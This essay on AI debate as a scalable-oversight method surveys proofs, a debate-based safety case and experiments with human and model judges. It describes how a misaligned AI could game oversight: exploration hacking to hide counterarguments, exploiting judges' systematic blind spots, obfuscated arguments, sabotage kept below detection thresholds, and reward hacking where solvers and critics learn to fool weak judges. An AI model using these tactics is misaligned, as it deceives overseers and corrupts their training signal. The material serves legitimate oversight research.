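The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with such an algorithm, $H$, which answers yes or no. On its own, $H(q)$ can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If Alice can offer a solution $x$ for it to check, it can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check. If Bob can then offer an objection $y$, Alice wins when

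$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

meaning that she has a solution that survives every objection. Each further round adds another layer. With polynomially many rounds, debate reaches *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question she couldn't answer alone. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where she is lying.

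| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up and that 15 isn't prime, and Bob wins. A range of about a trillion numbers would take only 40 rounds.

By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play gives the right answer. The judge is chosen to fit the problem. In the example, she has to rule only on the sums and the last number. A judge who ignored the debate and relied on her own estimate of the number of primes would be a different $H$, which the theorem doesn't cover.

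Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy. They infer that once a judge meets some standard, only the debaters' ability limits debate in practice. Whether people meet that standard is an open question.

### Settling one disputed step

The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest Alice has to know the exact number of primes in each range, and no known algorithm finds this quickly when the range is very large. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols in which an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements in these protocols doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

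In the simplest version, Alice writes out the whole computation, and Bob may challenge one step as wrong. The human judges only that step. For example, if a researcher asks whether more of the well-conducted studies on caffeine and learning find a benefit than find none, Alice keeps a running tally.

| Step | Alice's entry | Tally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study 1 is sound and finds a benefit | +1 |
| 2 | Study 2 is sound and finds no benefit | 0 |
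| 3 | Study 3 has a serious flaw, so leave it out | 0 |
| 4 | Study 4 is sound and finds a benefit | +1 |
| 5 | The tally is above zero, so the answer is yes | |

In fact study 3 is sound and finds no benefit, so the tally should end at zero and the answer should be no. Bob challenges step 3, so the human reads study 3, finds no serious flaw and rules for Bob. She would still read only one study if there were 400.

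People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for uncertain judgements. Alice states the probability that a human would call the study flawed, say 3/4. If Bob challenges this, many raters judge the study, and Bob wins if the share who call it flawed is too far from 3/4.

The number of raters depends on a constant $K$, which limits how sensitive the computation is to human answers. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by less than $K$ points. Even with $K=1$, the protocol as written needs about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because it has to detect a discrepancy of 1 in 600. The theorem guarantees only that the number of ratings stays the same as computations get longer, and a protocol that needs fewer ratings may exist.

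Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a computation is a circuit of about a million ($2^{20}$) simple logic gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, one bit for its output and two for its inputs, or 23 in all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate can efficiently decide exactly those problems for which the number of bits the judge has to read grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

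The judge reads very few bits, but the proof assumes that the debaters are all-powerful and that she never misreads a bit. If she misread 1% of bits, she would make at least one mistake in about a fifth of these debates, and a single mistake can send her to the wrong gate.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out an argument that a human could in principle check in full. Recursive debate, in which the debaters repeatedly split a claim and argue about one part, avoids this work. But in 2020 Beth Barnes described how a liar could win it with an *obfuscated argument*, in which both debaters may know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it. This strategy had already appeared in experiments with human debaters.

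*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two huge primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob learns from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors and no known method can find them in a reasonable time, so he has to guess which range to challenge. If the smaller factor is equally likely to be in any range, he has a one in ten chance of guessing right, and if he does, Alice divides that range into ten more.

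The judge can discount Alice's argument, but that doesn't help much here, because Alice would make the same argument if the number really were prime. If the judge accepts it whenever Bob fails to find a factor, liars win, and if she rejects it, honest debaters lose.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is *prover-estimator debate*, in which Alice still divides the problem into subclaims, but Bob only gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to his error, and if she is wrong, she loses the same amount. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

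Bob can now answer the false claim about primes without finding a factor. In a simple version where exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either. If she picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. If all ten subclaims were true and Bob still said 90%, she would gain 0.1 every time.

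Bob can also use this to attack correct arguments, by giving each of many true subclaims a slightly too low probability. If a conclusion needs ten independent subclaims to be true and Bob gives each a 90% probability, the conclusion's probability is about 35%. The protocol therefore guarantees a reward for honesty only if Alice can find a *stable* argument. An argument is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong.

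Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug is stable with $\rho=4$, however many studies there are. An argument that depends on every one of its subclaims has a $\rho$ equal to the number of subclaims. If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her conclusion even when it is true, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

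The guarantees are weaker than this outline suggests. With $d$ levels of subclaims, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$. For $\rho=4$ and five levels, that is 1/4,096, and training would have to detect a reward that small. If the number of subclaims at each level is fixed, the extra computation Bob needs grows only polynomially with the length of the question, the number of levels and the precision required. However, the bound includes a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper in July 2026 to correct an error in the main theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with one prover instead of two for computations that consult human judgement.

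### What happens if the judge ignores the arguments

In the models of competing advisers, the advisers already care about what the human does. A debater's reward depends on the human judge's verdict, so how she judges determines what the debaters learn.

Suppose that without help a judge picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time. If she ignores the arguments, a debater wins by giving the answer she already favours, so both debaters learn to give it. Her verdicts are then no worse than her unaided decisions, which is consistent with the freedom-to-ignore argument, but the trained system is also right only 60% of the time, however much it knows.

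The judge can cause this problem by ignoring only some of the debates. Suppose that, on questions where her first opinion is wrong, the honest debater wins 80% of the debates she listens to and none of those she ignores. If she ignores a fraction $w$ of these debates, the honest debater wins $0.8(1-w)$ of them. When $w$ exceeds 37.5%, this is less than half, and training rewards the false answer.

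A defender of debate can reply that the judge should listen to everything and discount only the bad arguments. This is more plausible with two advisers than with one, because she doesn't have to find the flaws in an argument herself. The opposing adviser earns a reward for showing them to her. Irving and colleagues extend this defence to attempts at manipulation. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to take over someone's mind, so if one debater needs several, the other can win by pointing out the manipulation.

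But a judge can also discount a good argument. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, which psychologists call *belief bias*. Irving and colleagues worry about a debate in which Alice opens with a false claim that the judge believes. Bob's reply may rest on premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. If the judge then uses her freedom to discount his argument, as the defender recommends, she rewards Alice for lying.

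### Errors that debaters can learn to exploit

A judge who picks the wrong winner in a random 30% of debates still rewards honesty 70% of the time, so these errors average out in training. But if she is wrong 60% of the time about one kind of question, the debaters learn to lie about it. She can have this weakness and still be accurate on average. Suppose she judges ten equally common kinds of question, and is right 95% of the time on nine of them and 40% on the tenth. She is right 89.5% of the time overall, but debaters trained to play perfectly against her would give the wrong answer to every question of the tenth kind.

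Debaters can also steer other questions towards the judge's weaknesses. Suppose a computation has 1,000 steps and she would always misjudge the same ten. She is wrong about only 1% of steps, but a dishonest debater who puts a false entry in one of those ten wins every time. In doubly-efficient debate, she makes only one judgement, so her errors don't accumulate, but a dishonest debater helps to choose which judgement she makes.

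Irving and colleagues' small experiment with images of handwritten digits shows something similar. The judge was a simple classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. Its errors on random pixels were fairly spread out, but in the debates, most successful lies were claims that another digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't disprove a false claim of an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

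The theory of doubly-efficient debate barely addresses this kind of error, because it treats the human's judgements as the standard of correctness. It assumes that any variation in her answers is random rather than systematic error. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues leaves open what debate can achieve if the human is wrong about some set of questions.

Irving and colleagues suggest practical remedies, including better instructions, training for judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and taking a majority vote among several judges. If each of 101 judges is independently wrong 40% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. But on a question where a common bias makes each judge wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Majority voting therefore reduces random errors, which training the AI systems could have tolerated anyway,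 but makes errors from shared biases more frequent.

For questions that people judge badly, the best outcome may be no answer. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater for admitting ignorance if it can defend the admission. One debater, Alice, might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Her opponent, Bob, would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which Irving co-wrote, suggests letting debaters block questions they expect people to be biased about. When a question is unlike those that people judge well, a system trained this way could report that it is uncertain.

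This would be a better fallback than the judge's guess, because it wouldn't train the system on her mistakes. But a debater who is about to lose also has a reason to block the question, so somebody has to decide whether the block was justified. Irving and colleagues admit that they could tell if Alice claimed ignorance too often, but might not notice if she failed to claim it when she should have.

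### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues' sketch shows what else a developer would have to establish before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent honest. The sketch has four main claims.

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to optimally.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps this fraction small after deployment.
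4. Errors at this rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The main threat to the first claim is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want humans to know about. Buhl and colleagues have some ideas for ruling this out but no reliable method. Irving and colleagues had raised the less sinister possibility that two honest debaters might forget how to catch lies, so that one could then start winning by lying.

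The second claim depends on the sketch's assumption of "good human input". Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate that explores every argument and reply, with simulated human judges ruling on each branch. Real debate is supposed to reach the same answers with far less work, which helps only if the exhaustive debate would be right. The developer must show that people's judgements have limited systematic error and that simulating them adds little further error. Developers could test judges in trial debates about mathematics problems with known answers, but the results might not apply to questions without known answers. Nobody knows how much error is acceptable, either. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

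Even a judge who is right about everything she sees can help a false conclusion win. Alice might use a term in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense in the next, so that each subclaim is true but the argument fails. A judge who sees only one subclaim won't notice. Cross-examination can catch such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose among true arguments to influence what else the judge believes.

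The last two claims depend on the low-stakes setting. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for, say, 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre, and they use the paper only if it survives several debates about whether it is sound. They lose little by refusing a paper, so the freedom to ignore advice protects them at this point, provided that the debates reveal which papers to refuse.

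Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, and 0.1% of them are bad. If successful sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions, the expected ten aren't enough. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each error does as much harm as possible. But if the judges have a consistent blind spot covering 1% of the agent's actions, the agent could take 100 bad actions without losing reward. Further training wouldn't correct them, because it would rely on the same judgements.

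Their bound on the total loss over $T$ decisions shows the same problem. It grows in proportion to

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\varepsilon' T,$$

where $\rho$ is now the greatest possible loss from one decision, $k$ is the delay before retraining and $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate of a well-trained agent. The first term comes from the delay, and its share of the loss per decision shrinks as $T$ grows. The second adds $\rho\varepsilon'$ for every decision, however long training continues. Any systematic error by the judges is part of $\varepsilon'$.

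Buhl and colleagues limit the agent to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, partly because they expect less systematic bias in such questions. Where one bad action could be disastrous, they suggest holding debates about possible actions before the agent takes any, but say they are far from confident in this approach. They also say the whole argument is not very strong with current techniques.

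### A human who may carry out a check wrongly

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) presents a model in which the human can make mistakes. The model has one AI system instead of two debaters. The AI makes a claim, and a human reviewer tests it with a series of small checks.

In their example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. She lists every requirement, such as no speaker being in two places at once, and picks one at random. The AI points to the relevant entries, and she compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails or she runs out of time, and accepts it only after enough checks have passed. She can choose what to ask about, but she can't accept the schedule just because the AI's explanation impressed her.

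The guarantee uses two bounds for each round. Let $q$ be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly, and let $c$ be the least chance that she carries it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that she gets wrong. Its chance of passing a round is therefore at most

$$\bar q = 1-c(1-q).$$

Each passed check multiplies the evidence by $1/\bar q$, and the judge accepts the claim once the evidence reaches $1/\delta$. Zhang and colleagues prove that under this rule she accepts a false claim with probability at most $\delta$, no matter how the AI adapts its answers.

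More checks make this error rarer, but they also give her more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose she wants $\delta$ to be 5%, and a correct check exposes a false claim at least half the time, as a randomised test of matrix multiplication does. If the AI always answers adequately, she has the following guarantees.

| Chance that she carries out a check correctly | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
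|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 80% | 6 | 26% |

The method is useful only if each check is likely to expose a false claim. If a schedule has 100 requirements and one of them fails, a random check finds the conflict 1% of the time. Even an organiser who never made mistakes would need 299 random checks to get $\delta$ down to 5%, while checking every requirement in turn would take at most 100.

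Zhang and colleagues do not establish the two bounds, which must be worked out for each application. They tested the approach only in simulations, with a second language model as the reviewer. The answers that the reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate for some tasks and models but not others.

The bound on her mistakes is probably the hardest to establish for a capable and misaligned adviser, because it has to hold whatever the AI says. Suppose she gets 90% of checks right when the AI explains itself clearly, but only 60% when it tries to confuse her. To reject false claims, she has to plan for 60%, so she needs nine checks instead of six. A true claim that is clearly explained might then pass only 39% of the time.

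## Experiments in which people judge with one AI adviser or two

The proofs about debate assume that the judge is accurate enough. Experiments can measure how accurate real people are and test the freedom-to-ignore argument. In the most useful designs, the judge answers a question alone, hears from one or two AI advisers, and then answers again. Experimenters can then count how many judges gave up a right answer and how many corrected a wrong one. If people reliably ignored bad advice, they would almost never give up a right answer.

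### Consultancy

In *consultancy*, a single AI system argues for one answer, and the judge can question it before deciding. Researchers often compare debate with this design. They usually assign the system's answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one about half the time.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe this as simulating a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train AI systems on people's ratings. In the worst case, the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so training on their ratings doesn't make a model favor right answers. The judge can then learn only from the model's arguments, not from which side it takes.

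Random assignment also makes the scores comparable. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the baseline is 50% in both designs. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time, as will a judge who picks between two debaters by tossing a coin.

### Early experiments

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue for competing answers in one or two turns, and this did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) let debaters quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. Debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models did help both human and model judges.

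Hiding the text is a crude way to imitate a gap in ability, because a debater can win just by quoting the right sentence. Kenton and colleagues therefore tried nine tasks with 128 questions each, including mathematics and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Language models played every role. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. The safety argument, however, is about whether advice beats the unaided decision, and the results on that question were mixed. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, weaker judges did about as well, or only slightly worse, when they answered alone.

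### Judges with views about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people as judges for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. After giving a first answer, each judge spent three rounds with either one consultant or two debaters, all played by GPT-4o with access to reference sources. The study included 448 sessions of each kind.

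Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy had large effects in opposite directions, which mostly cancelled out.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argues for | Sessions | Judge right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

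When the consultant argued against a right answer, half of the judges gave it up. Across all sessions with a wrong consultant, accuracy fell from 61% to 37%, while with a right consultant it rose from 62% to 84%. The judges had some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, since they moved to the consultant's answer more often when it was right (75%) than when it was wrong (51%).

Rahman and colleagues report that judges changed their answer in 60% of the sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them. This seems to contradict their statement that disagreement with the consultant "frequently triggers resistance".

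Judges with mainstream views did worst with a consultant, their accuracy falling from 63% to 56%, whereas with debate it rose from 64% to 71%. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they abandoned it 61% of the time, compared with 39% for the sceptics. Their general agreement with scientists evidently didn't keep them from being misled on specific claims. The sceptics became more accurate with both designs, and debate's advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant for them.

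Confidence only partly protected judges from giving up right answers. Among judges who were at least 70% confident in a right answer, 27% gave it up after consultancy and 13% after debate. Among the least confident, 41% did so after consultancy and 12% after debate. The rate at which judges corrected wrong answers did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy at any level of confidence. The second adviser helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers.

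Debate also made judges' confidence a little more informative. Their final confidence had a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. Someone who always reported 50% would score 0.25, so after consultancy, the judges' stated confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right than a constant 50% would have been.

In the published version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change. They report that debate beat consultancy by 4–10% across the two subjects.

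### Judges who knew little about the subject

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. One question was about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the US banned them, and the false one was that it funded research into them and then lost interest.

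Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example about whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues call the people who chose correctly *grounded* and the others *erroneous*, and they aimed for similar numbers of each. The participant then answered the specific question, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, heard from one or two advisers, and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the advisers. Each participant judged only one session, whereas 68 people produced 896 sessions in the COVID-19 study.

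| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 80 | 92 |
| Right before advice | 51.25% | 41.3% |
| Right after advice | 48.75% | 57.6% |
| Gave up a right answer | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 |
| Corrected a wrong answer | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 |
| Average confidence before and after | 57.4 and 73.4 | 58.2 and 67.9 |

Among judges who began right, 44% ended up wrong with a consultant, compared with 11% after debate. Judges who began wrong corrected themselves about as often in both groups (41% with a consultant and 35% after debate). The COVID-19 study found the same pattern. The question about supersonic flights suggests a reason for it. An adviser defending the false statement can argue that nobody bans something that doesn't exist. A consultant can say this unopposed, but in a debate the other side replies that Concorde carried passengers from 1976.

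Many of the people who "began right" were probably guessing, since accuracy before advice was close to 50%. A guesser who follows a consultant that is right half the time is still right half the time, so consultancy hardly changed average accuracy in this experiment. The mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study knew more to begin with, so consultancy could lower their accuracy more.

The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the groups' final accuracy is weaker evidence. The debate group finished nine points ahead, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. It also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The groups' tasks differed too, since one group read a finished debate and the other had to question the consultant themselves. The difference in how many people gave up right answers is much harder to explain by chance.

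The erroneous judges, who started with a false general belief, gained most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right. The grounded judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. Neither increase was statistically significant by itself.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. Their accuracy was 58.4%, up from 50.6% on the original question, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over. However, the increase wasn't significant, and the confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%.

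Consultancy raised average confidence by 16 points without making people more accurate. This is worrying for any safeguard in which a supervisor asks for help only when she feels unsure. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debate. In a pooled sample, 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those made with confidence of at least 85. A developer could use only these confident judgements as a training signal, but they made up just 28% of the total.

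### Voting and discussion among judges

The same study tested whether several judges do better than one. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had seen the same debate, and combined their answers without letting them talk to each other. With majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With more weight given to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study.

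Voting itself probably added only a little. If three people are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 65% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority did. Even with weighted votes, groups in which most members had started with a false general belief were right only 44% of the time.

In two further experiments, people discussed the question after the debate, either with each other or with two language models. The percentages in the paper imply that 127 people took part in the human discussions and 105 in the mixed ones. (With the other three conditions, the total is 493, not the 507 that Carro and colleagues report.) In the human groups, the debate raised accuracy from 52% to 63%, and accuracy was 62% after the discussion. In the mixed groups, discussion raised accuracy from 54%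 to 57%, which could be chance. People became about five points more confident in both kinds of group.

Carro and colleagues also ran discussions among language models. When every member of a panel was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, correct minorities gave up their view more often than mistaken ones, even though the correct ones had started out more confident. In panels of three, members in the minority gave up their view 26% of the time when they were right and 18% when they were wrong. In panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%.

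This result may not apply to people. Carro and colleagues had instructed the models to hold true or false general beliefs, and they suggest that the models may have held on more firmly to the false ones. When the panels mixed different models and personalities, mistaken minority members changed their minds more often than correct ones (28% compared with 11% in panels of seven). Requiring identical models to agree lowered accuracy the most, from 49% to 44%. A panel of judges that share one model is therefore a poor substitute for independent opinions, especially if they have to reach a consensus.

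### What happens when the adviser chooses its side

Critics of these experiments object that consultancy is an unfair comparison because nobody would deploy an adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues themselves say this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

In the COVID-19 study, people ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If they responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, one that was right 70% of the time would leave them right about 70% of the time, the same as debate. One that was right 90% of the time would bring them to 79%. A consultant would need to be right only a little more than half the time to improve on their unaided decisions. So these experiments give no reason to prefer debate for someone choosing an adviser that is usually right.

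However, on the questions that the adviser gets wrong, the 90% consultant would still lower people's accuracy from 61% to 37%, a drop that average accuracy hides. A developer who trains on people's judgements also needs them to reward right answers more than wrong ones. In the COVID-19 study, people accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, so their judgements would favour right answers on average but would still often reward wrong ones.

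Kenton and colleagues tested an *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The judges, which were weaker language models, were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. Training on their verdicts could therefore reinforce the consultant's existing mistakes. In an *open debate*, one debater chooses its answer and the other opposes it. Judges were slightly less likely to accept a correct choice than in open consultancy, but much more likely to reject a wrong one.

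### When a critic helps a weak judge

Advice can also make model judges less accurate by leading them to wrong answers on questions they would have answered correctly alone. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before hearing any advice. Its accuracy fell to 77% after consultancy and 79% after debate, although only the drop after consultancy was statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48% after debate, while GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it provides information the judge lacks. This could explain why people became more accurate in the same study.

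Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a more precise condition. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In some runs, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an answer it considered wrong, so the objection about forced advocacy doesn't apply to the comparison with consultancy.

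In three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. A simpler prompt for the judge halved the gain to 7 points in one of these pairs. In the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference.

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge then checked its claims. This is a plausible hypothesis at best, because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two. But the examples in their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* show what checking involves.

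In one task, a program had to produce a tree with a given number of nodes and total of subtree sizes. The proposed program checked only that the total wasn't smaller than the number of nodes. With no critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out that a tree with $n$ nodes has a total of at least $2n-1$, so three nodes can't give a total of 3. The judge worked through the bound, tried this case and rejected the program.

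In another task, a critic correctly said that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge accepted the program, wrongly replying that it handled zero separately. This judge, gpt-oss-20B, was also less careful when there was a critic. Among its correct verdicts, it had checked the solution 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate.

These cases show that a judge can test advice rather than simply follow or ignore it, as the successful judge did with the criticism. The unsuccessful judge was free to ignore the critic and did so, which in this case was under-trust. Removing all later rounds of argument made almost no difference to the judges that benefited from debate, so most of their benefit came from one specific objection.

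### Advisers that try to agree

A different approach lets the two advisers change their answers. In Jiang, Chen and colleagues' *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models start with different answers and look for the point their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, either can keep its answer or adopt the other's. In the debate condition used for comparison, both must defend their original answers to the end.

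Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Weaker models acted as judges, with the following average accuracy.

| What the judge hears | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No advice | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Two advisers trying to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

All three kinds of advice were much better than none. But a judge who picked one of the two proposed answers at random would have scored 50%, so these judges got nothing from the debates beyond the list of possible answers. If they had known which adviser in each pair was more accurate and always taken its answer, they would have scored 64.6%, better than with any of the three designs.

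When the collaborating advisers agreed, as they nearly always did, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge was free to reject the answer, but in practice it deferred. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the advisers, whom Jiang and colleagues assume to be broadly honest. If one adviser persuades the other of something false, the judge will almost certainly accept it. Debate offers some protection against a misaligned adviser because the opponent has to keep objecting, but it is less accurate when the advisers are honest. Jiang and colleagues also found that the advantage of collaboration disappeared with stronger judges, who did slightly better with debate.

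### Using debate in training

In the experiments described so far, the advisers didn't learn from the verdicts. Other researchers have used verdicts to train advisers, which could make the advisers more honest or teach them to exploit the judge.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first increase in judges' accuracy from training models to debate. A small later experiment, *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, generated up to 20 answers to each of ten coding questions and kept the one the judge liked best. Choosing from more answers made the model win more often but made its answers less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect.

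Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this with full training on competition-style mathematics problems. The model being trained wrote solutions, and a weaker model with fixed abilities judged whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, whose reward rose as the solver's fell. The developers didn't use the right answers to set these rewards, but they knew them and could measure how often training rewarded mistakes.

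Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy began to fall, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, it took much longer for the judge's verdicts to become less reliable. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy also held up as training continued. This matters more in practice, because without known answers a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

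The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. They think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained on an easier set of problems. They found that solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

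A drawback of word limits is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues also used the known answers to train the critic, rewarding it for moving the judge towards the truth. The critic learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy and hard to change. A judge that rarely changes its verdict is harder for a bad critic to mislead, but it also gives a good critic little reward for finding a real mistake.

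## Raters who check AI output with an AI assistant

AI developers pay raters to judge whether a model's answers are correct. A rater might read one sentence of a chatbot's reply, check it on the web and mark it accurate or inaccurate. Developers use these ratings to train the model or to measure how often it is wrong. Rating gets harder as answers get longer and more specialised, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind have built assistants that examine an answer first and show the rater what they found. Experimenters assign consultants and debaters a side to defend, but these assistants have no assigned side, so they mislead the rater only when they make a mistake.

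Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, describes how her team at Google DeepMind tests an AI assistant that helps raters check AI output. The raters are worse at checking facts than the assistant, which is worse than expert fact-checkers, and the team uses the experts' answers to measure whether the help brings raters closer to the truth. She warns that a rise in average accuracy can hide over-trust, so researchers have to look separately at the cases the assistant gets wrong.

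### Chat assistants and critics

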